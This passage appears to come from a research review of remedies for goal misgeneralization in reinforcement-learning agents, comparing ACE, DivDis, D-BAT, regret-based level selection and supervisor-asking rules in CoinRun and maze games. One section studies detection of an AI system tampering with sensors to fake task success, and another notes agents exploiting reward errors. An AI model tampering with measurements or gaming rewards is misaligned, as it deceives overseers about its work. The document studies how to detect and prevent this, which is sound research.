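With $k=1$ for each kind of disagreement, the algorithm picks frames 2 and 3. The loss on each frame is $-\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.7 \approx 0.87$. Training reduces it by pushing head 1 towards "yes" and head 2 towards "no" on the ledge, and the reverse at the bare wall. If the heads reach 0.95 and 0.05 on frame 2, its loss falls to about 0.10. This loss does not push the heads apart on frames 1 and 4.

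This is a form of self-training, because the network's own guesses become its training targets. The heads have to differ slightly at the start, and the algorithm amplifies the difference. The names in the table are only a person's interpretation of the heads.

The bound matters because the algorithm always picks $k$ examples, even if fewer conflicts exist. If frame 3 were replaced with another frame of running in mid-level, to which both heads assign 0.1, no frame would show a bare wall. The algorithm would still pick a frame for $T_{01}$, in this case frame 4, with a loss of about 1.71. Training would then push head 2 to output "yes" on an ordinary frame of running. The head could do this and still fit its labels only by using some detail that distinguishes this frame from the fixed-coin frames.

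Daniels and colleagues start the bound at 0 and raise it steadily during training to make early mistakes less likely. This substantially improved results when they used a high bound on data with a low mix rate.

### Independence and total disagreement

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, penalises the mutual information between the two heads' answers on unlabelled data, which pushes those answers towards statistical independence. They chose this over simply rewarding opposite answers because two heads that always give opposite answers on the new data can rely on exactly the same feature. For example, a second head could detect the wall and answer "no" wherever the first answers "yes", without having learned anything about coins.

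The other main method makes opposite answers the aim. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which first trains one model in the ordinary way and then trains a second that fits the labels but disagrees with the first on unlabelled data. For each unlabelled example, the penalty is

$$-\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big),$$

which is zero only if the two models certainly disagree. In one of their illustrations, a model that takes a porcupine for a crowned crane has learned a feature that the two animals share. A second model that must disagree about the porcupine can't use that feature, so it has to look for something else, such as the crane's beak. Pagliardini and colleagues train the models one after the other because training them together was unstable.

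Each method builds in an assumption about the mix rate. In HappyFaces at a mix rate of 20%, the correct pair of classifiers differs on 20 of every 100 unlabelled images and agrees on the other 80. D-BAT penalises all 80 agreements. If half the images show smiles and half have the word "HAPPY", DivDis also penalises the correct pair, since independent answers would differ on 50 images. ACE with a total bound of 10% picks only 10 images. All 10 can be real conflicts, so the correct pair has no disagreement loss.

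Daniels and colleagues prove this in general. They ask when the true pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible value of each method's loss. For D-BAT, this happens only at a mix rate of 100%. For DivDis, it happens only at

$$r^* = a(1-b) + (1-a)b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of unlabelled examples for which the first and second concepts are true. This is 50% if both concepts are evenly balanced. In a set of celebrity photographs with very unbalanced concepts, it was about 75% in one condition. For ACE, the true pair achieves the minimum whenever the bounds don't exceed the real shares of conflicting examples.

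The proof doesn't show that ACE will find the true pair. Daniels and colleagues point out that the true concepts also minimise the ordinary training loss, since they fit the labels perfectly, yet ordinary training usually learns the same shortcut twice. Any two heads that fit the labels and disagree confidently on $k$ examples of each kind reach zero loss under ACE, so the network's inductive bias still has to favour the useful pair.

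### Six datasets

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets in which the two concepts always went together in the labelled data:

- points in a plane, which the network can classify by either coordinate
- handwritten digits joined to pictures of clothing
- handwritten digits joined to pictures of cars or trucks
- land birds and waterbirds, photographed on land or on water
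- celebrity photographs, in which hair colour goes with gender
- pairs of sentences, in which contradictions always contain a negation word

The experiments varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data and measured accuracy on both concepts, using three random seeds. ACE did better than the other methods when its bound was below the true mix rate but fairly close to it. DivDis and D-BAT lost accuracy when the mix rate moved away from the one their losses assume. These results agree with the proofs, although three seeds is a small sample.

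The comparison may be a little unfair to D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues used disagreement weights of 0.1 or more on five of the six datasets, although they note that D-BAT's inventors found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. They chose the settings using the labelled and unlabelled data together, without labels from the new conditions, and acknowledge that this procedure is less justified for D-BAT than for ACE.

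For ACE, the total loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled data almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the test data. A lower loss on the labelled data alone went with worse test results, because a network can fit those labels perfectly by learning the shortcut. The total loss therefore makes it possible to tune such a method without looking at test scores.

But Daniels and colleagues did use test labels at one point, to match the heads to concepts before scoring them. The heads have no names, so someone has to match them, as a person did in the CoinRun experiment. The accuracies therefore show whether one of the two heads was the right classifier, assuming someone can recognise it.

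### Waterbirds with a few exceptions

In a second experiment, Daniels and colleagues used the original version of the bird dataset, called Waterbirds, whose labelled images include some waterbirds on land and land birds on water. The labels now contain some evidence for the intended concept that a network can learn from. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly. "ACE 0.5" is ACE with a bound of 50%, and the worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

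| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |

ACE and DivDis both recognised birds much better than ordinary training did, and the difference between them was well within the variation between runs. ACE was clearly better at classifying the background, by about 18 points of accuracy. That would help little for someone who only wants a bird classifier, but it matters more when nobody knows in advance which concept is intended, because the classifiers for both concepts then have to be good.

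The bound of 50% suited this dataset. With a bound of 10%, ACE's background accuracy fell to 74.0% and its worst-group accuracy to 53.9%, barely better than ordinary training and well below DivDis. When the bound is too low, the guarantee still holds, but ACE picks few images and so does little to separate the heads. On birds, D-BAT did worse than ordinary training, at 60.2%, with a spread of 19.4 points between runs. When Daniels and colleagues gave the second head true background labels, D-BAT reached 89.6%.

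### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering, which is closer to the worries about advanced AI that motivate Aligned AI's work. In this setting, several sensors report whether a task succeeded, and an AI system can tamper with them so that they report success after a failure. On trusted data, where nobody tampers, "the task succeeded" and "every sensor reports success" are always both true or both false. On untrusted data they can differ, and the goal is to tell real successes from fake ones.

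The system never tampers when the task really succeeded, so the sensors and the real outcome can conflict only when the sensors report success and the task failed. The algorithm therefore uses only these examples. No labels are needed to choose between the heads, because the one that outputs "no" when the heads disagree must be the one that tracks the real outcome.

The experiment used two datasets from an existing benchmark, small language models and eight random seeds. ACE detected fakes better than DivDis on both datasets, and both methods beat the simple baselines. Another method, which Daniels and colleagues call probing for evidence of tampering, did best on both datasets. It learns from untrusted cases in which the sensors contradict one another, which suggests that attempted tampering only partly worked. ACE came within one percentage point of it on one dataset but not on the other.

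ACE did this without using the untrusted sensor readings, so it could still work against a system that never leaves contradictory readings. But the 10% bound roughly matched the share of fakes among the untrusted cases. Someone using the method against an unknown system wouldn't know that share, and the system might influence it by tampering less often.

Aligned AI partly funded the 2025 paper, and the company's two founders are among the authors. Independent replications would therefore be useful, although the paper does report where ACE did worse than another method.

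### Choosing the bound

A user who doesn't know the mix rate can try to infer it as Daniels and colleagues do, by running ACE with many different bounds and measuring the loss on held-out data. When the bound is below the true rate, the heads can find enough real conflicts and the loss stays low. When the bound is above the true rate, the algorithm has to force disagreements and the loss rises. The user then picks the highest bound before the rise.

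This gave a very strong signal on the synthetic images and a moderately strong one on real photographs. The weak point is deciding how much of a rise is too much. Daniels and colleagues chose their threshold using the true mix rates and the test results, and they don't know whether it would work on other data. They list sensitivity to the bound as one of the algorithm's two fundamental limitations.

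The other is that the heads may disagree about something irrelevant. A second head could fit every labelled bird photograph but differ from the first on unlabelled photographs because of their lighting. ACE's loss would be low and the held-out loss would probably look fine, but neither the extra head nor the disagreement would be useful. Daniels and colleagues suggest that future work add penalties to keep the network's internal representations of labelled and unlabelled data similar.

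### How much depends on the network

An earlier study of DivDis and D-BAT, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), explains why irrelevant disagreement is a general problem. It proves that disagreement alone does little to guarantee that any of the classifiers is accurate. Suppose there are two unlabelled pictures and the correct answer for both is "yes". Three classifiers could answer "yes, no", "no, yes" and "no, no". Any two of them disagree on at least one picture, yet none gets more than one right. More generally, for $n$ unlabelled pictures, there can be $2n-1$ classifiers that all fit the training data, differ from each other on at least half of the pictures, and do no better than guessing.

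Real networks do better than this because they favour some solutions over others. That preference has to lead to the useful second solution, and Benoit and colleagues found that whether it does depends heavily on the network. On two image datasets, replacing the best combination of network design and pretraining (earlier training on other images) with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. No network was best on both datasets, and performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, didn't predict which network would work.

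Training more classifiers did not help. With the second-best network on the bird images, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two or five classifiers, and DivDis stayed at around 50%. These figures are for the best classifier in each set, so a better way of choosing couldn't have raised them.

Benoit and colleagues also confirmed that each method works best at a particular mix rate, with accuracy falling by up to 30 points at other rates. In a simple two-dimensional task at a mix rate of 50%, D-BAT's second classifier was the exact opposite of its first, the failure Lee and colleagues had warned about. DivDis found the intended classifier at that rate, and D-BAT found it at 100%.

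Their most surprising experiment showed that the best network depends on the unlabelled data. They used D-BAT to train a simple fully connected network and an 18-layer image network called ResNet18, keeping the labelled photographs the same. With one set of unlabelled photographs, the simple network scored 89.2% and ResNet18 scored 56.7%. With another set, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. The two networks learned different shortcuts from the same labelled photographs, and D-BAT's second classifier can only be good if the first one's shortcut fails on the unlabelled data.

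ACE came out later and addresses the dependence on the mix rate if the user can choose a suitable bound. It doesn't obviously address the dependence on the network. Daniels and colleagues used one network for all their photographs and another for their text classification, so their results don't show how much ACE's success would change with a different network.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train diverse classifiers without separate unlabelled data, which would be convenient when nobody can collect new examples in advance. But if the method has only fixed-coin levels to train on, it is hard to see how it could separate the coin from the end wall.

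### From pictures to reward hypotheses

Each head could use the published loss to learn a reward hypothesis for CoinRun by predicting whether a frame earns a reward. None of the 2025 experiments tested this, and two features of games make the task harder than classifying birds.

One is that rewarded frames are rare, which makes the bound hard to set. The 2023 agent could have saved 2,500 frames while exploring its 50 levels. Suppose it touched a coin far from the wall in 15 levels, which gives 15 frames because touching the coin ends the episode. Suppose it also spent 10 steps at a bare end wall in each of 10 levels, which gives 100 frames. The mix rate is then 115 in 2,500, or 4.6%. A total bound of 10% would force the heads to disagree on 250 frames, at least 135 of them wrongly.

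The bound for coin frames can be at most 15 in 2,500, or 0.6%. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 unlabelled images, and 0.6% of 64 rounds down to zero, so the algorithm would never pick a coin frame for that kind of disagreement. A batch would need at least 167 frames for the algorithm to pick one, and more than a third of random batches of that size would contain no coin frames. An experimenter could avoid this by oversampling coin frames, but that requires knowing that coins matter. Treating the last ten frames of each episode as one group might work without that knowledge, though the group would also include deaths.

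D-BAT would be a poor choice for these frames because it would push the models to disagree on the 95% where neither the coin nor the wall is relevant. DivDis looks more suitable than its results on images suggest. The coin and wall concepts are almost independent because both events are rare, so their mutual information is only about 0.0002, compared with about 0.17 if both heads detected the wall. The penalty is therefore lower for the right pair, but it would be just as low for many other pairs of rare events, including pairs unrelated to the goal.

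The other difficulty is that the policy determines which frames the heads receive. Daniels and colleagues' unlabelled pictures stay the same throughout training, but an agent's frames and their mix rate change as it learns. An agent that learns to get the coin early in every level stops visiting bare end walls. If the experimenter kept training the heads on its latest frames, one kind of conflict would disappear from the data, and any bound above zero for that kind would force the heads to disagree in that way on frames without such a conflict.

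The experimenter could instead collect the frames once and then keep the heads fixed, but the heads' mistakes would then do more harm. An error rate of one in a hundred is good for a bird classifier, but in a reward hypothesis it creates places where the agent can get reward for nothing, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning tends to find them. If a head wrongly gives a reward of 1 for standing beside a certain crate, an agent that stays there for a full episode of 1,000 steps collects a discounted return of about 632, compared with less than 1 for getting the coin. Giving each hypothesised reward only once per episode would remove most of this incentive, although the agent might still go to the crate first if it is closer than the coin.

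## Other remedies tried on the same kind of testbed

Some remedies for goal misgeneralization use extra information about the intended goal instead of producing several candidate goals. The information comes either from rewards on levels where the possible goals require different behavior or from a supervisor during play. Diversity methods are worth using only if they do as well with less of this information, or when nobody can supply it.

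### Moving the coin in some training levels

If the coin is sometimes away from the end wall in training, going right no longer earns every reward. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different shares of levels where the coin was placed at random, with reward available in all levels. When only 2% of levels had random coins, agents ran past the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares helped more.

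It's surprising that 2% is enough, because an agent that follows the proxy still earns nearly all the reward. In the ACE experiment, an agent that only moved right missed the coin in 44.5% of random-coin levels. If 2% of training levels have random coins, such an agent loses about 0.9% of the available reward.

Levels where the proxy fails make up only 0.9% of episodes, but the agent may spend a much larger share of its time on them. Suppose a level takes 100 steps when the agent gets the coin and the full 1,000 when it ends up at a bare wall. In 1,000 episodes, the agent would then spend about 9,000 steps on levels where the proxy fails and about 99,000 on the rest, so about 8% of its experience would come from the former. This might explain why so few of these levels are enough, but it is only a guess.

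Shah and colleagues instead picked a random horizontal position from the last part of the level, in steps of 10% of its length, and dropped the coin there until it landed on something solid. Agents trained with coins in the last 20% of the level also collected coins placed anywhere else. The coin moved often during training but never far, whereas Langosco and colleagues rarely moved it but could place it anywhere in the level.

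A small range of positions did not work as well in Maze as in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear, and agents relied on its location until the region was quite large. In the largest mazes, a 5 by 5 region spans a fifth of the width, the same fraction as in Shah and colleagues' CoinRun levels. Yet Mini and colleagues studied a network trained with the cheese in that region, and it failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

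Useful variation can also come from episode length rather than object positions. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer tests they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost the same as agents trained on the full 200 steps.

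All these fixes required the experimenters to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues consider this the main difficulty, since a designer would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deployment. For example, a designer who thinks of moving the coin has already noticed that the agent might confuse it with the end of the level.

### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an algorithm find the informative levels. It looks for levels with high regret, which is how much less a policy $\pi$ earns on a level $\theta$ than the best possible policy would:

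$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximises an agent's average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training adds an adversary, an algorithm that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on those levels. For example, an agent that always goes to the corner of a maze has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere.

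Their first theorem covers ordinary training, assuming it can stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the share $\alpha$ of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is at most $\varepsilon$, training could stop at a policy that perfectly pursues the proxy in deployment. That policy falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return for the intended goal, where $\beta$ is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment and $C$ is the margin by which the proxy can fall short on each of them.

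The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy. On levels that don't distinguish the goals, this policy is also optimal for the intended goal. On the other levels, its return is at most 1 below the best possible, because returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its average shortfall in training is therefore at most $\alpha$. If 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner is within 0.01 of the best average return.

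The theorem shows only that ordinary training can fail. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment with 2% random coins, ordinary training succeeded even though the proxy was nearly optimal.

The second theorem guarantees that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible (the minimax regret) earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return for the intended goal in deployment, whatever mix of levels deployment contains. The policy in the theorem sees the whole level, so a single policy could play every level perfectly, and the minimax regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels.

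The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have picked. It's also weaker when the agent can't see everything, because even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret. This applies to CoinRun, where the agent sees only the area around its character and might have to choose between two routes before the coin comes into view.

### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three small maze games:

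- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to reach that corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests.

One study varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents with no distinguishing mazes and with only distinguishing mazes. It then measured each agent's average return on 256 distinguishing mazes.

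Ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent it. The 10% threshold is well above the 2% that worked in CoinRun, but the games differ in many ways, and Langosco and colleagues didn't test shares between zero and 2% there.

Both regret-based methods keep a store of high-regret mazes and train the agent on them. The simpler one can reuse only mazes the generator has already produced. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored mazes to create similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods avoided misgeneralization when 1% of the generated mazes were distinguishing, and some versions did so at lower shares. The adversary usually picked distinguishing mazes much more often than the generator produced them.

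Both methods have to estimate regret, which requires knowing how well the best policy would do. One estimate uses the highest return achieved on that maze so far. The other uses a program that solves the maze exactly, which is possible in these simple games but rarely in practice. With the exact solver, ACCEL avoided misgeneralization in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 generated mazes was distinguishing.

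ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests when it estimated regret from the agent's past attempts. If a maze has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent opens one chest and then collects keys, its current return equals its best past return as long as it has never opened more than one chest there. The estimated regret is then zero, even though the agent could have opened all three chests, so the adversary does not favor that maze. High returns are hard to reach by chance when there are few chests, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues see better regret estimates as a particular challenge for future work.

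The methods also struggled when distinguishing mazes were extremely rare, and they can't work if the generator never produces one, unless they can make one themselves. ACCEL can do this if its changes can turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. With such changes, it prevented misgeneralization even when the generator produced no distinguishing mazes. The designer then doesn't have to identify the proxy, but does have to write a program that can move the cheese independently of the corner.

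Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that this approach should improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary would be better at finding rare informative situations. But they assume that the reward is right in those situations. A designer's reward is more likely to be wrong in unusual cases, so an adversary that searches for high regret might train the agent on the levels where the reward is wrong.

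Regret can't be computed on ACE's unlabelled levels because they have no reward, but ACE could still be combined with a regret-based search for levels. If one hypothesis rewards the coin and another rewards the end wall, an adversary could search for levels where a policy trained on one has high regret under the other. A person could then say which behaviour was right on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a similar direction, proposing methods that treat the true goal as uncertain on rare levels.

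### Asking a supervisor

Trinh and colleagues tested rules for deciding at each step whether to use their fixed-coin agent's action or that of a supervisor trained on random-coin levels. They did not retrain the agent. They ran each rule on 1,000 random-coin levels and compared the average rewards when the supervisor was used equally often. They didn't set a penalty for using the supervisor because the appropriate penalty varies between applications.

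Five of the rules asked for help when the agent was unsure, for example when its most likely action had a low probability. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds by running the agent on fixed-coin levels. A threshold that would trigger help on 20% of steps there also triggered it on about 20% of steps on random-coin levels, and the same was true at other percentages, so moving the coin didn't make the agent noticeably less sure of its actions overall. All five rules did about equally well.

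Two other rules used an anomaly detector trained on observations from fixed-coin levels. The detector maps these observations into the smallest sphere it can and treats a new observation as unusual if it lands far from the centre. With the game image as input, it did only slightly better than the uncertainty rules, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels. It did better with the agent's internal features, but still only about as well as asking at random moments, and its requests weren't linked to the coin appearing in the middle of a level.

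A follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 ways of learning when to ask an expert for help, in 19 environments that included Procgen games. No method was consistently best, and all of them performed substantially worse than the best possible rule.

They also had to choose among candidate rules without access to the supervisor or the test levels, so they trained a weaker version of the agent on fewer levels and used the original agent as its supervisor on the training levels. They kept the rule that worked best for this pair. This simulates a lack of skill well, but probably not a wrong goal. In CoinRun, both the weak agent and its simulated supervisor would go right, so the simulation would never include a case where the agent needs help because it is ignoring the coin.

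### Does the agent represent the coin?

To find out how much better a rule for asking could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more switching rules, this time with reward on random-coin levels, so that training would favor using the coin if the rules could detect it. One rule took the game image as input, and the other took the agent's features from the layer just before its output.

The first rule triggered calls to the supervisor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present, which probably means visible on the screen, and never when it was absent. The second rule triggered requests for help mostly near ledges, and less often when the coin was present. Trinh and colleagues infer from this that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, which would explain why the rules based on that state did poorly. They also infer that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that aren't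 immediately relevant to reward.

The evidence doesn't fully support a conclusion that strong. The second rule could have had information about the coin and used ledges anyway because they worked well. It also received only the features just before the output. Those features mainly have to determine the next action, so earlier layers might still detect coins. A more direct test would train a simple classifier on each layer to predict whether a coin is visible. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's value estimate was sometimes sensitive to the coin's pixels, which suggests some information about the coin enters the network.

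Diversity methods depend on the features available to their reward hypotheses. Suppose the two hypotheses are small output heads added to the trained fixed-coin agent, with the rest of the network frozen. If the agent's features are the same for a ledge with or without a coin, neither head can tell the two apart, however strongly the algorithm pushes the heads to disagree. One head might instead reward reaching the end of the level and the other being on a ledge, so a person choosing between them would have no coin hypothesis to pick.

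One solution is to train the hypotheses on the game images with a new network. ACE used raw frames, but Armstrong and colleagues don't say whether the network that processed them came from the agent. Training a network to predict rewards may also make it better at detecting coins than training it to choose actions, because the reward arrives exactly when the character touches the coin. This may not work, because on fixed-coin levels the character touches the coin and reaches a certain distance from the end wall at almost the same time. A network already trained to recognise many kinds of objects in other images might be a better starting point, but the choice of pretrained network can make a large difference, as Benoit and colleagues found with classifiers.

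### Predicting and detecting the wrong goal

Two works from 2026 may help designers predict or notice a wrong goal. Brown and Young developed a method that uses an agent's training history to predict which objects it will prefer. The method represents the agent by a few numbers that determine how much it favours features such as being red or cross-shaped, then simulates how training would change these numbers if the agent were trying to reach its training goal as often as possible. Its predictions fit the choices of 298 maze agents well, including agents with kinds of training history that the method hadn't been fitted to. A designer could use the method to compare training plans before running them, although it currently needs a list of the relevant features.

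Their results also suggest that a wrong goal may be difficult to correct late in training. When an agent's first and second goals shared a feature, the agent came to favour that feature more strongly and learned to value the second goal's other feature much less. If CoinRun agents behave similarly, an agent trained first on fixed-coin levels and then on random-coin levels might learn less about the coin than one trained on both from the start. This would need to be tested in CoinRun, where one of the competing features is a direction rather than a colour or shape.

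*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies in the form of decision trees, which a person can read as a sequence of simple tests. In one case study, an agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner of a small grid. Its policy solved this layout, but the tree showed that the agent had not learned the general goal. Reading the policy can therefore reveal such a problem before anyone builds a test level.

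This example is easier than CoinRun. The goal and the lava were always in the same place, so the policy may have learned little more than one route, and its failure elsewhere would then come from a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. A tree that plays CoinRun from a 64 by 64 image would also be much harder to read.

### Extra information and measured effects

The results in the table below are not directly comparable because the experiments used different games, agents and measures of success. The most useful missing comparison is with an ordinary agent given the true reward on the same 50 random-coin levels that ACE explored without reward. Fifty levels are 0.05% of the 100,000 on which Langosco and colleagues trained their agents, far below the 2% they found to be enough. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, agents trained in the ordinary way misgeneralized at shares that low. If ordinary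 training also failed in CoinRun, ACE's use of unlabelled levels would have a clear advantage over rewarding the agent on them.

| Remedy | Extra information | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random coins in training (Langosco and colleagues) | Reward on some levels with the coin away from the end | With 2% of such levels, agents ran past the coin far less often |
| Coins in the last 20% of the level (Shah and colleagues) | Reward on levels with a small range of coin positions | Agents also got coins placed anywhere else in the level |
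| Choosing levels by regret (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | A level generator that can produce distinguishing levels, with correct reward on them | In Cheese in the Corner, 1% of distinguishing levels was enough, compared with about 10% for ordinary training |
| Asking a supervisor (Trinh and colleagues) | A supervisor that pursues the intended goal, available during the test | Every rule beat never asking, but none that did without training on the test levels clearly beat asking at random |
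| ACE (Armstrong and colleagues) | 50 unlabelled random-coin levels, one human choice, and further training on random-coin levels without the game's reward | Coin rate of 71.70%, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent |
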